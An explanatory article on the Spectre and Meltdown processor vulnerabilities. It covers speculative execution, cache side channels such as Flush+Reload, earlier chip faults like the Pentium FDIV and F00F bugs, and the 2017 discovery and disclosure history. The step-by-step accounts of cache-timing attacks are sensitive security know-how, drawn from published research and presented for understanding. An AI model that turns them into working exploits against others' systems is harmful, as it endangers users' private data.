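# Spectre, Meltdown and hardware faults found years after deployment

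## How processors run instructions early and what traces they leave

Spectre and Meltdown are two families of security faults in computer processors, which researchers made public in January 2018. Both let a program read memory it is not allowed to read, such as another program's passwords. They arise from techniques that make processors fast, so a computer can leak data even when its software contains no mistakes. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Horn and colleagues found the Spectre weakness in every processor they tested that runs instructions speculatively, including designs from Intel, AMD and Arm. Billions of devices contain such chips. Manufacturers had carried the weakness through successive generations of chips before anyone described it. The case is therefore also relevant to other technologies that inherit their design from earlier versions, including neural networks.

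### Waiting for memory

A program is a list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, loading the value at some address, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero. A processor's work is timed by a clock. An addition takes about one clock cycle, while fetching a value from main memory takes far longer. Wulf and McKee (1994) pointed out in *Hitting the Memory Wall* that processors and memory chips were both getting faster exponentially, but processors were improving at a higher rate, so the gap between them was bound to widen.

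According to *The memory performance gap*, a 1996 Intel Pentium Pro ran at 200 million cycles a second and waited about 300 nanoseconds, or 60 cycles, for main memory. Chips and Cheese's *Pushing AMD's Infinity Fabric to its Limits* reports a wait of 82 to 83 nanoseconds on a recent AMD desktop processor. That is more than 400 cycles at five billion cycles a second, a round figure for such a chip. The wait grew about sevenfold in cycles because its length in nanoseconds fell by a factor of less than four while processors became 25 times faster in cycles per second.

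Caches hide much of this delay. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data, because programs tend to use the same data again soon. It stores them in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. Processors have several levels of cache, with the smallest and fastest closest to the core (the part of the chip that executes instructions). A core checks the nearest level first, then the larger ones, and reads from main memory only if none of them has the line. The cache then keeps the new line and removes an older one to make room.

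### Running ahead

Even with caches, a core would be idle much of the time if it ran instructions strictly in order. Out-of-order execution avoids this by running each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready. For example, while a load waits for memory, the processor can run the next instruction if that instruction does not need the loaded value. The technique goes back to an algorithm that Tomasulo published in 1967.

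A structure called the reorder buffer tracks all the instructions in flight. They may finish in any order, but they leave the buffer in program order, a step called retirement, and their results become final only then. The processor handles an error from an instruction, such as a division by zero, only when that instruction is due to retire. It then discards the results of all later instructions, some of which may already have run. The buffers are large. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) reports that Intel's Skylake processors could have 224 instructions in overlapped execution, and PC Gamer's *AMD Zen 5 architecture* gives 448 entries for AMD's Zen 5, up from 320 in Zen 4.

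Branches are the main obstacle to filling such a buffer. At a branch, the next instruction may depend on a value that is still being fetched from memory. In speculative execution, the processor saves a checkpoint of its registers (the handful of values it is working on), predicts which path the program will take and continues along it. When the value arrives, the processor checks the prediction. If it was correct, the processor keeps the work and has saved a few hundred cycles. Otherwise, it restores the checkpoint and starts down the right path, having lost little more time than it would have by waiting.

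The guesses come from branch predictors, circuits that record how earlier branches turned out. A conditional jump usually contains its own destination, so the predictor only has to guess whether the jump will be taken. It uses a pattern history table, which in the simplest designs has a one-bit or two-bit counter for each entry. An indirect branch is harder to predict because the program computes its destination while running. The processor predicts it using a branch target buffer, which stores earlier destinations. A function return goes back to wherever the call came from, so the processor keeps a list of recent calls in a return stack buffer. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) also lists a branch history buffer, which records recent branches to help predict indirect ones.

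Branch prediction tables are small, and many processors use only part of a branch's address to find its entry. Two branches in different programs can therefore share an entry, so one program's earlier branches can affect predictions for the other. In ordinary use, the resulting wrong predictions slow programs slightly. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, which is the basis of Spectre.

### Keeping programs apart

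Each running program, or process, uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses using page tables that the operating system maintains. The processor translates memory in units called pages, commonly 4,096 bytes each. Every process has its own page tables, and a special register points to the ones in use. When the operating system switches to another process, it changes that register, which replaces the whole map. Looking up an address from scratch is slow because the tables are in memory and have several levels, so the processor keeps recent translations in a separate cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB).

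The page tables also hold permissions. One bit per page marks whether ordinary user programs can access it or only the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a user program tries to read a kernel page, the processor raises an exception, which interrupts the program and hands control to the kernel. The kernel normally then ends the program.

Until 2018, operating systems relied heavily on this bit. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues explain in *Meltdown* that these systems placed the entire kernel in every process's map so that a program could call the kernel and return without a change of tables. Because the kernel also needs to work on every program's data, its part of the map covered all physical memory on Linux and OS X, and a large fraction of it on Windows. Every program therefore had valid addresses for nearly everything in memory, and only the permission bit, which the Meltdown attack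 bypasses, prevented the program from using them.

### Two kinds of state

The instruction set architecture, the contract between hardware and software, defines the instructions, the registers and what each instruction does to registers and memory. The contents of those registers and memory form the architectural state, which a program can read directly. The rest, including cached lines, TLB entries and predictor tables, is microarchitectural state. The contract does not describe this state, so manufacturers can change its design from one chip to the next. A program cannot read it directly but can sometimes infer it from how long operations take.

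Hill and colleagues recount that since IBM's System/360 of 1964, the industry has defined correct hardware by its functional behaviour, leaving out timing. A processor that ran the wrong instructions and then restored every register was correct by that definition. Engineers now call the cancelled instructions transient instructions. Data they fetched stayed in the cache, and designers had no reason to remove it because the definition did not cover the cache. Kocher and colleagues write that people assumed such errors were safe because the processor reverted their results. According to Hill and colleagues, the design rested on the belief that speculation was a "black box" that attackers could not observe.

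The belief was mistaken because of side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as the time an operation takes. Hill and colleagues give the example of TENEX, a 1970s operating system whose password check gave correct answers but still leaked the password. It compared a guess with the password letter by letter and stopped at the first wrong letter. An attacker could place a guess in memory so that its second letter fell on a new page. If the system touched that page, the first letter was right. An eight-letter password over 26 letters has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can confirm one letter at a time needs at most 208 guesses.

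### Flush+Reload, step by step

Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, turned the cache into a precise side channel of this kind. Their method needs a page of memory that the spying program shares with its victim. Such pages are common, since operating systems save space by keeping one copy of a library for all the programs that use it. Each round has three steps:

1. The spy flushes a chosen line of the shared page, using an instruction that removes it from every level of cache.
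2. The spy waits while the victim runs.
3. The spy reads the line again and measures how long the read takes. A fast read means that the line is back in the cache, so the victim has probably used it. A slow read means that it came from main memory.

Cache reads and memory reads are easy to tell apart by their timing. On an Intel Core i5-3470, Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 reads of each kind. Virtually all reads from the nearest cache took 44 cycles, including the time taken to measure, and more than 98% of reads from memory took between 270 and 290. No memory read took less than 200. A victim on another core leaves its line in the third-level cache, which all the cores share. Reads from that cache take 22 to 39 cycles longer than reads from the nearest one, so Yarom and Falkner set the threshold at 120 cycles. The processor reorders instructions, so the measuring code needs barrier instructions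 to keep unrelated work from running between the two clock readings.

The researchers demonstrated the technique on GnuPG, an encryption program. GnuPG ran a multiplication step for each 1 in the secret key and skipped it for each 0, so they could infer the key by watching which code entered the cache. From a single signature or decryption, they recovered an average of 98.7% of the key bits when the spying program and GnuPG ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines on the same computer.

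In their paper, Yarom and Falkner warned that speculative execution could pull lines into the cache that the victim never officially used, and they advised attackers to filter out these false positives. The later Spectre and Meltdown attacks depend on those lines.

### Page 84

Lipp and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a toy program. It has an array of 256 pages, one for each possible byte value, and none of the array is in the cache at the start. The program also holds a byte called data, set to 84 in this example. Its first instruction deliberately causes an exception. The next one multiplies data by 4,096, the size of a page, and reads the array at that position, which is the start of page 84.

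According to the instruction set, the second step never happens, because the exception stops the program and transfers control to the kernel. But reading the array does not depend on the result of the failing instruction, so an out-of-order processor may already have begun the read by the time it handles the exception. It then discards the value, leaving registers and memory unchanged.

A Flush+Reload scan, run for instance from a routine that the program has set up to catch the exception, then times one read from each of the 256 pages. In the published measurement, the read from page 84 is fast and the other 255 are slow. The number of the fast page is the value of data. Processors fetch neighbouring lines in advance when they detect a regular pattern, but this prefetching stops at page boundaries. Spacing the positions a whole page apart therefore prevents it from producing a second fast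 page.

The program already had access to the number 84, so it has stolen nothing, but the experiment shows that a transient instruction can write a value into the cache and that ordinary code can read it back. The attacks use a secret in place of that number. In Meltdown, the attacker's own transient instructions fetch the secret from kernel memory, while Spectre causes the victim's code to fetch it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) describes all these attacks as the same sequence of steps: prepare the microarchitecture, trigger a cancellation, encode data during the transient instructions, let the processor discard them, and recover the data. The cache is the most convenient carrier, but others are possible. For example, a transient instruction could keep an arithmetic unit busy, and a second program could detect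 the delay.

These attacks require the attacker to run some code on the machine. Lipp and colleagues assume that the attacker has an ordinary user's privileges and no physical access, and that the operating system has no bugs and has its usual protections switched on. The requirement is easy to meet, because cloud customers run their own code on computers they share with strangers, and a web browser runs code from nearly every site it visits. Kocher and colleagues wrote a version of Spectre in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory of the browser process running it.

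### Errata and microcode

Processors also have more ordinary faults, which manufacturers publish as errata, notices that a chip departs from its specification. Intel (2026) lists 37 for its Core Series 3 processors in a document three months old, and marks 36 of them "No Fix". Many are trivial. For example, one USB port may send 15 pulses when the standard requires 16, but the receiver needs only two. Another erratum can hang the computer when the chip is colder than 5°C and one supply voltage is low. AMD (2025) defines errata in much the same way for its EPYC 9005 server chips.

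*RemembERR*, a database of Intel Core and AMD errata from 2008 to 2022, contains 1,128 unique entries. Nearly half appear only when two or more conditions coincide, which makes them hard to catch in testing, and some persisted across 11 generations. Errata don't cover every security flaw, because an erratum is a departure from the specification and the instruction set doesn't specify timing. A chip can therefore implement its instruction set correctly and still leak a secret through its cache, as the commentary *Why 'Correct' Computers Can Leak Your Information* points out about Spectre.

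Manufacturers cannot rewire a chip after sale, but they can change part of its behaviour through microcode, the low-level control code that breaks complex instructions into simpler steps. The original microcode is stored in read-only memory. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues worked out how updates function on older AMD chips. The computer's firmware or operating system loads a patch into a small memory on the processor, along with up to eight addresses in the original microcode. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it continues in the patch instead. The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer must load the update again at every start. Intel processors have supported microcode updates since the Pentium Pro of 1995, and AMD processors since the K7 of 1999. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode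 as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) notes that these updates spare manufacturers product recalls.

Microcode patches cannot fix some faults, and the extra checks they add can slow the processor. On the AMD chips that Koppe and colleagues studied, fixed circuits decode most of the common, speed-critical instructions, so a microcode patch does not affect those instructions. On AMD's K7, the update mechanism itself was defective.

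## Defective chips from the Pentium to Haswell, 1993 to 2014

Before 2018, people in the industry thought of a faulty processor as one that gave wrong answers or stopped working. Most such faults appeared only in errata lists, but a few became expensive public controversies. The best known is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in March 1993. It is usually called the FDIV bug, after the chip's instruction for floating-point division, which handles numbers with fractional parts.

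### Division by table

The Pentium's predecessor, the 486, divided much as people do on paper and found one binary digit of the answer per clock cycle. The Pentium found two per cycle with an algorithm called SRT, named after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. The slow part of long division is choosing each digit, because a digit that is too large forces a second attempt. SRT avoids second attempts by allowing negative digits, so the next step can correct a digit that was slightly too large. In decimal, the digits 3 and −1 would stand for 30 − 1, or 29.

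Each step starts with the divisor *d* and a remainder *p*. The processor picks a digit *q* from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the next remainder is 4 × (*p* − *qd*). The method works as long as *p* stays between −8/3 and 8/3 of *d*. A suitable digit leaves *p* − *qd* between −2/3 and 2/3 of *d*, and multiplying by 4 restores the original range. Sometimes two digits are suitable, such as 1 and 2 when *p* is between 4/3 and 5/3 of *d*. This tolerance lets the processor choose the digit using rounded values of *p* and *d*. It takes seven bits of the remainder and four of the divisor, and looks up the digit in a table of 2,048 cells.

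Many of the cells stand for remainders that cannot occur, and Intel filled those with 0. Five cells at the upper edge of the region for the digit 2 should have held 2 but also held 0. A division that reached one of them subtracted nothing when it should have subtracted 2*d*. The next remainder was then out of range, and later digits could not correct the error.

For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined a faulty chip under a microscope and worked out the table from its transistors. He found 16 wrong cells, including the five already known, and traced them to a shortcut in the Pentium's arithmetic. To save time, the chip stores the remainder as a sum and a set of postponed carries, and adds only their leading bits when it uses the table. The result can be one cell too low, so the designers had to move some boundaries in the table down by one cell. They mistakenly moved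 the upper boundary of the region for 2 as well. By luck, other choices in the table keep every division away from 11 of the 16 wrong cells. Only a rare series of carries leads to the other five, so about one random division in nine billion goes wrong.

Intel gave a different explanation in 1994, saying that a script had left out a few entries when it copied the table into the chip's design. Shirriff doubts this because the missing cells follow a mathematical boundary, and he suspects that the "script" was the program that calculated the table. The transistors are good evidence that the cells follow that boundary, but not of how the wrong boundary got into the design.

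The Pentium had a built-in test that read every cell of this table and computed a checksum. The test could detect a manufacturing defect, but the chips passed because the factory had correctly reproduced a wrong table.

### Nicely's twin primes

Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. He ran the calculation on several computers and added a Pentium in March 1994. According to Nicely's *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), the first sign of trouble came on 13 June, when the program's count of primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He searched some 3,000 lines of code and found a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into processor instructions. Nicely thought this bug was the cause and rewrote parts of the program.

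On 4 October, the new version gave different sums on the Pentium and on a 486. Nicely traced the difference to one pair of primes and found that the Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. The compiler or the circuitry connecting the processor to other parts of the computer could still have caused the error. Nicely ruled them out over the next weeks by repeating the division in other software, on a 486 with the same type of connection, and on two more Pentiums, one of them on display in an office supply store.

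Six days after Nicely called, Intel's technical support still had no explanation, so on 30 October he e-mailed about a dozen people and magazines. Two days later, the message was on a public CompuServe forum. Intel then told him that it had already found the fault in its own tests and had samples of a corrected chip. It had known about the fault since May or June but had not told its customers or, apparently, its support staff.

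Tim Coe, an engineer who designed division circuits, reconstructed the Pentium's algorithm from examples of its wrong answers. Coe also found the most famous example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449136241 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068902038 |

The divisor is 3 × 2²⁰ − 1, which in binary is a 1, a 0 and then twenty 1s. Multiplying a divisor by a power of two makes no difference to the division circuit, so this one is equivalent to a number just below 3. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* lists the dangerous divisors as numbers slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or those numbers multiplied by a power of two. Edelman (1997) later gave a new proof that every divisor at risk has six consecutive 1s in positions 5 to 10.

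Anyone with a spreadsheet could check a computer by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727. A sound processor returned 4,195,835, and a flawed Pentium returned 4,195,579.

### Once in 27,000 years, or every 24 days

Intel argued that hardly anyone would encounter the error. It assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely and that a spreadsheet user made 1,000 divisions a day, which gave one wrong result about every 27,000 years. On 12 December, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers and published its own estimate of one error every 24 days.

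IBM Research (1994) pointed out that the numbers in a spreadsheet are not random. For example, rounding makes 4.1 − 1.1 come out just below 3, and dividing by such a number can trigger the error. In tests with sums of dollars and cents, between one result in 300 and one in 2,000 was a risky divisor. IBM chose a rate of one in 1,000 and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger the error, or one bad division in 100 million. It also assumed about 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day, or 4.2 million daily.

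The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. IBM's point about bit patterns accounts for a factor of 90, and the rest comes from the assumed number of divisions, which is the weaker part of IBM's case. Gwennap objected that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and that nobody enters 4.2 million different numbers in a day. IBM also had a commercial interest because it sold a competing processor, the PowerPC.

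Ordinary users' experience supported Intel's analysis. Nicely, who thought that analysis the more realistic, noted that none of roughly a million Pentium users had reported the error in more than a year. He also knew of two public computers at his workplace that kept their flawed chips for five years, and nobody ever claimed the reward offered for encountering an error caused by the bug in normal work. But the average error rate did not reflect the risk to heavy users. Gwennap estimated that an engineering program making 100 million divisions a day would produce a wrong result about every three months, and some mathematicians could expect one a day. The program would continue with the wrong number without warning them.

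### The replacement

At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. This policy caused more anger than the fault itself, and on 20 December Intel dropped it and offered any owner a free replacement for the life of the computer (Intel, 1994). Intel's *1994 Annual Report* records a charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the faulty processors. Before the policy changed, Gwennap had expected the replacement programme to cost less than $10 million, and had estimated that recalling all four to five million flawed chips would cost more than $1 billion.

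Programmers could also avoid the bug in software. Their programs checked each divisor for the dangerous pattern and, if they found it, multiplied the dividend and divisor by 15/16 before dividing, which removed the pattern without changing the quotient. This helped only recompiled programs, and Nicely estimated that it slowed them by perhaps 20%.

Intel could not repair the Pentium with a microcode update because the chip's microcode was fixed at manufacture. Intel originally intended the Pentium Pro's patchable microcode for its own testing, but Shirriff writes that the company learned from the FDIV bug how useful it would be for repairing chips after sale.

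Shirriff found that Intel had removed hundreds of transistors to correct the Pentium, although the press reported that it had added some to supply the five missing entries. Besides filling in those entries, Intel put the digit 2 in all the unused cells of the upper region, which left a simpler pattern that needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

### A single instruction that froze the Pentium

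In November 1997, an anonymous post in an internet newsgroup revealed another Pentium fault. One invalid instruction could freeze the whole computer until someone restarted it. The fault became known as the F00F bug, after the instruction's first hexadecimal digits.

The Pentium's F00F bug involved an instruction that compares a value with one in memory and may replace the one in memory. A prefix locks the bus, the shared connection to memory, so that nothing can interfere between the read and the write. If a program names a register where the instruction needs a memory address, the processor should raise an exception, and the operating system should end the program. According to *The Pentium F00F Bug* in Dr. Dobb's, the Pentium detected the error but left the bus locked while trying to read the address of the routine that handles it. The processor then stopped, because a locked read must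 be followed by a locked write and none came.

No compiler produces this instruction, which helps explain why the fault went unreported for more than four and a half years. Once it was public, any user of a shared server could bring the machine down for everybody. In a description that Aleph One (1997) forwarded to a security mailing list under the title *Pentium processor invalid instruction erratum*, Intel stressed that the fault corrupted no data in memory.

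Intel published a workaround within a week, and owners kept their chips. The operating system marks the page that holds the list of exception routines as absent or read-only. The processor's attempt to use the list then causes a page fault, which it can handle even with the bus locked, and the operating system takes over. According to Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1997), marking the page absent slowed ordinary page faults somewhat, while marking it read-only did not suit Windows 95.

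### AMD's page-table erratum

AMD's first quad-core processors had a fault that was harder to trigger, though avoiding it had greater drawbacks. The server version, an Opteron code-named Barcelona, came out on 10 September 2007, and the desktop version, the Phenom, on 19 November. News of the fault spread in early December, less than three months after the first launch. The Tech Report established that AMD had known about the fault before it launched the Phenom, and InformationWeek's *AMD Bitten By Barcelona Quad-Core Bug* reports AMD's statement that it had notified customers by then.

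The fault is usually called the TLB bug, and it concerns cached copies of page table entries. Each entry has one bit that records whether a program has used the page and another that records whether it has changed it. AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained* describes how an update of these bits could go wrong:

1. A core starts to update an entry in its own second-level cache.
2. Before it finishes, other activity pushes the old copy out into the shared third-level cache.
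3. The core completes the update and puts the new copy back in its own cache.
4. Another core finds the old copy in the shared cache and uses it.

If the second core then changes its copy, the two cores work from different versions of the same entry. The computer may crash or continue with corrupted data and no error signal. AMD confirmed that a benchmark suite on 64-bit Windows Vista and a virtual machine running Windows XP both triggered the fault. AnandTech never encountered it in its own tests.

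The workaround, a change to the computer's firmware, made the processor fetch page table entries from main memory instead of the cache. Shimpi (2008), in *AMD's B3 Stepping Phenom Previewed, TLB Hardware Fix Tested*, measured the effect on a 2.3 GHz Phenom. Video encoding slowed by 3.1% and 3D rendering in one program by 10.1%, but the file-compression program WinRAR slowed by 72.8%, from 1,348 to 367 kilobytes a second. AMD had put the slowdown at about 10%. bit-tech's *AMD's Phenom TLB errata benchmarked* (2007) reports average losses of 13.8% to nearly 20% in The Tech Report's tests. A high average can come from a few programs that use memory heavily, so many desktop users were better off leaving the workaround off and accepting the small risk.

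That risk was more serious for server customers, so AMD restricted Opteron shipments to selected customers who had been able to test their systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Announces First 'fixed' Quad-core Opteron Systems 7 Months After Launch*, the first servers with corrected chips arrived the following spring. The corrected chips move an entry to the shared cache whenever a core modifies it. In Shimpi's test, one of them ran WinRAR at 1,357 kilobytes a second.

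### A worn disk port and a disabled feature

In 2011 Intel recalled the chipset used with its new Sandy Bridge processors. A chipset is a companion chip that connects the processor to disks and other devices. A circuit behind some of the disk ports could degrade over time, until the attached drives slowed down or disconnected. Intel stopped shipments within weeks of the launch and produced a corrected version. Software could not reverse the wear, and because manufacturers solder the chipset to the motherboard, repairs required replacing the whole board.

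Intel's Haswell processors, launched in 2013, introduced transactional memory, which lets a program group several memory operations so that they take effect together or not at all. This can remove much of the time that programs running on several cores spend waiting for one another. In 2014, about a year after the launch, Intel disclosed that the feature could cause unpredictable behaviour, and was able to switch it off with a microcode update. The processors otherwise worked as before, but their owners lost a feature they had paid for.

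### How the faults came to light

The time from first sale to public description ranged from a few weeks for the Sandy Bridge chipset to 56 months for F00F. FDIV took about 19 months. Part of the variation is due to how rarely each fault occurred. Shirriff observes that FDIV errors were too rare for Intel to catch before launch but just frequent enough for one persistent user to notice. F00F took longest because triggering it required an instruction that nobody had a reason to write.

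All five faults also violated the specification. A division has one correct result, an invalid instruction must raise an exception, and two cores must not hold conflicting copies of the same data. People could therefore check a chip's behavior against a known requirement. Nicely, for example, ran the same calculation on a Pentium and a 486 and got different results.

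## Twenty years unnoticed, then found by several teams in 2017

Nicely's method of comparing two processors' answers could not have exposed Spectre or Meltdown, because an affected processor gives the same answers as a sound one. Researchers found the faults by studying timing. Such research began in the 1990s but focused on other targets for most of the next twenty years.

### Early warnings

The Pentium Pro of 1995 was the first processor in Intel's x86 line to run instructions speculatively. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) notes that Intel sold it for demanding uses such as multi-user servers. The processor therefore had to keep each user's programs away from other users' data, but its design accounted only for direct access. A groundbreaking paper on extracting encryption keys through side channels came out in 1996.

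*The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, a May 1995 paper by Sibert, Porras and Lindell, examined how suitable Intel's processors were for secure systems. It described several pitfalls, including a covert timing channel through the cache and the TLB that two cooperating programs could use to pass information the system meant to keep separate. It also argued that hardware protection received much less scrutiny than software, and that this was becoming harder to justify as chips grew more complex. The warning fell well short of describing Spectre or Meltdown, because a covert channel needs a program that already has access to the information and is written to leak it.

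Ten years later, attackers no longer needed an accomplice. Intel's Pentium 4 could run two streams of instructions on one core, and both used the same caches. Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* showed in 2005 that code in one stream could monitor the other's cache use and in many cases steal its encryption keys. Percival thought most advanced undergraduates could turn the description into a working attack within a few weeks, according to Netcraft's *Researcher Attack Could Expose SSL Certs on Shared Servers*. Also in 2005, Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete 128-bit key for AES, a standard encryption method, by timing a computer remotely for about a day.

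Branch predictors also leaked information. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier attacks that extracted it from the branch history and the branch target buffer. Flush+Reload followed in 2014.

Intel's manuals had already described the behaviour that Spectre and Meltdown exploit. Horn quotes a passage on "implicit caching", in which memory can enter the cache even though the program never accessed it in the normal sequence. The passage lists branch prediction as one cause and applies to processors from the Pentium Pro's generation onward. Its heading includes the Pentium 4, so it was probably many years old by 2017.

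### The edge of the kernel

Operating systems load the kernel at a random address so that attackers cannot easily find the code they want to misuse, a defence called KASLR (kernel address-space layout randomization). Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, credits Hund, Willems and Holz with noticing in 2013 that when a user program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the read before it reports the error. The time this takes depends on what is at the address, so a program could work out where the kernel was, though not what it contained.

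Anders Fogh, a malware analyst who studied processors mostly in the evenings, and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology found another way to map the kernel. They used prefetch instructions, which let a program suggest data for the processor to load into the cache. These instructions don't check permissions. Intel had warned in its manual that prefetching certain addresses could cause long delays. In *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, Fogh and Gruss (2016) measured the execution time, which averaged from 181 cycles for a page already in the cache to 383 for one that was not.

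Other research in 2016 focused on the branch predictor. Evtyushkin, Ponomarev and Abu-Ghazaleh used it to defeat address randomization, and Felix Wilhelm extended their method to hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. In December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors offered no effective way to clear the branch predictor's state between programs. Fogh later wrote that by then the Meltdown bug was "surrounded on all sides", a single remaining blind spot.

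### An idea that nobody believed

Fogh and Gruss shared a hotel room at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2016, and stayed up late discussing whether a program could read the kernel's data, not just locate it. According to a Taipei Times account based on interviews, Gruss replied that chipmakers would have found such a hole in testing and would never have shipped chips with it. Fogh raised the idea again in November with Michael Schwarz, also from Graz, who thought Intel would not have made such a large blunder.

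Around the new year, Fogh connected the idea to speculative execution. By his own account, he got a Spectre-style attack working on his laptop in March 2017 while in the audience at a conference talk. Later that month he pitched the project to the Graz researchers, but they were sceptical, and neither they nor Fogh had time to work on it.

Jann Horn, who knew nothing of this, was 22 and worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security holes. Davies (2018), in *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History*, recounts that Horn began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 just to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code. He learned from them that data fetched on a wrong guess stays in the chip, and realised that the code he was working on might leak secrets. His colleague Wilhelm pointed him to the work on branch predictors, which had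 used the predictor to learn about a victim's code. Horn saw that he could instead use it to steer the victim. On 1 June he reported the two variants now called Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm. That report did not mention Meltdown, which he tested later and reported before the end of July.

Fogh published his own attempt, *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), on 28 July, without knowing of Horn's reports. He planned to read a kernel address and immediately use the value to choose a second address, which the program was allowed to read. If the processor ran both steps before it dealt with the error from the first read, the second read would leave a trace in the cache. Fogh put 300 additions in front, each dependent on the one before, to delay the error long enough.

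The plan rested on four assumptions:

1. The processor keeps running later instructions after it has noted the violation.
2. Those instructions run before the processor acts on it.
3. They can load data into the cache.
4. They receive the forbidden value.

Fogh ran his test on an Intel Broadwell laptop chip, first using a kernel address that held zero. Reading the second address afterwards took 71 cycles on average, compared with 286 when he left out the instruction that should have loaded it. This confirmed the first three assumptions. He then made the kernel address hold 4,096, which should have moved the trace one page further on. The trace did not move, and Fogh concluded that Intel's chips probably replace a forbidden value with zero.

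That conclusion went too far, because the experiment showed only that the value had not arrived in those runs on that chip. Similar tests by other people on Intel processors succeeded four months later. Fogh did recognise the importance of what had worked. He wrote that speculative execution continued across the boundary between user programs and the kernel, and that its cancelled results could leak. He called this a Pandora's box, but few people reacted.

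### Rediscovery

By mid-2017 the Graz team had written KAISER, a change to Linux that hid the kernel's layout. That autumn the team noticed that engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were pushing hard to get it into Linux, sometimes without explaining why. Amazon had found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer and still wanted every Linux user to have it. Protecting the kernel's layout did not justify such a slowdown, so Schwarz and colleagues suspected that the companies knew of a much worse attack.

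In late November, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel employee working at the German firm Cyberus Technology, discussed Fogh's post with friends in Dresden. He tried the idea that night and by two in the morning had code that supported it. The Graz team ran similar tests on Sunday 3 December and read kernel memory that afternoon. Both groups told Intel within about a day of each other. Intel replied on 13 December that others had already reported the problem.

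Paul Kocher had found Spectre separately. He had left a full-time post at the chip company Rambus that year and begun studying how processors trade security for speed. According to a Wired report that Gruber (2018) quotes, Intel told the Graz researchers that theirs was the fourth report of the new class of attack in a few months.

### The embargo

Researchers commonly give manufacturers 90 days to repair a fault before publishing it, but 216 days passed between Horn's first report and the disclosure. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* points out that repairing a processor flaw requires many companies to cooperate, which also makes the secret harder to keep. According to PCWorld, Intel said afterwards that it had used the time to verify the findings and develop updates with other companies. Horn told a conference that he had heard nothing for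 months until Intel called in early December, but a Google spokesman said that the two sides had been in touch regularly.

Linux is developed in public, so people could see the repairs but not the reason for them. Simon Willison's Weblog (2018) quotes an observer who thought the page-table change had "all the markings of a security patch" prepared against a deadline. On 2 January 2018 The Register, a technology news site, reported that Intel's chips had a serious flaw. The companies had planned to announce it about a week later, according to *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* in Communications of the ACM. They spent a day and a night trying to agree on what to say, and Intel and the researchers went public on 3 January with some patches unfinished. Shortly before Intel's press call, AMD said in its own statement that its products were at little or no risk. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading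 Linux developer, complained about how the companies had handled the matter, according to All About Circuits.

### Seven years or twenty-two

The latent period of a fault is the time from the first shipped product that has it to its first public description. For Meltdown, its length depends on whether one counts only tested chips. Lipp and colleagues wrote in January 2018 that the attack worked on Intel designs "since at least 2010", and the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, reports successful tests on generations released as early as 2011, which gives a latent period of about seven years.

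The better-known figure comes from the same website, which describes every Intel processor with out-of-order execution as potentially affected. That includes nearly all Intel processors since 1995, but not the Itanium line or Atom chips from before 2013. This would give a latent period of about 22 years, but the figure is inferred from the design. An out-of-order processor is vulnerable to Meltdown only if it passes on the forbidden value before it enforces the permission, and AMD's do not. In their 2020 version of the paper, Lipp and colleagues list most Intel processors as vulnerable, along with all of IBM's Power designs and some from Arm.

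The inference is safer for Spectre, although Kocher and colleagues also tested only chips from the 2010s. Spectre makes a victim's code read memory that the victim is allowed to read, so it needs only speculation and a cache that keeps traces of it. It is less clear whether anyone could have used it in practice on a Pentium Pro. Hackaday argues that the difference in speed between cache and main memory has since grown, making the leak easier to measure.

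### Why it took so long

The most obvious reason the flaws went unnoticed is that they produced no wrong answers. Anyone who timed the cache could see signs of them, such as Yarom and Falkner's false positives, but these looked like noise.

The specification also gave engineers nothing to test against, because it left out timing. Intel first responded in January 2018 that the chips were "operating as designed". Kocher told Communications of the ACM that even a program in assembly language, the form closest to the machine's own instructions, is a "fiction" that does not reflect what the hardware does. This explains why chips passed the manufacturers' tests. It also undermines Gruss's 2016 argument, which relied on tests that did not look for this kind of fault.

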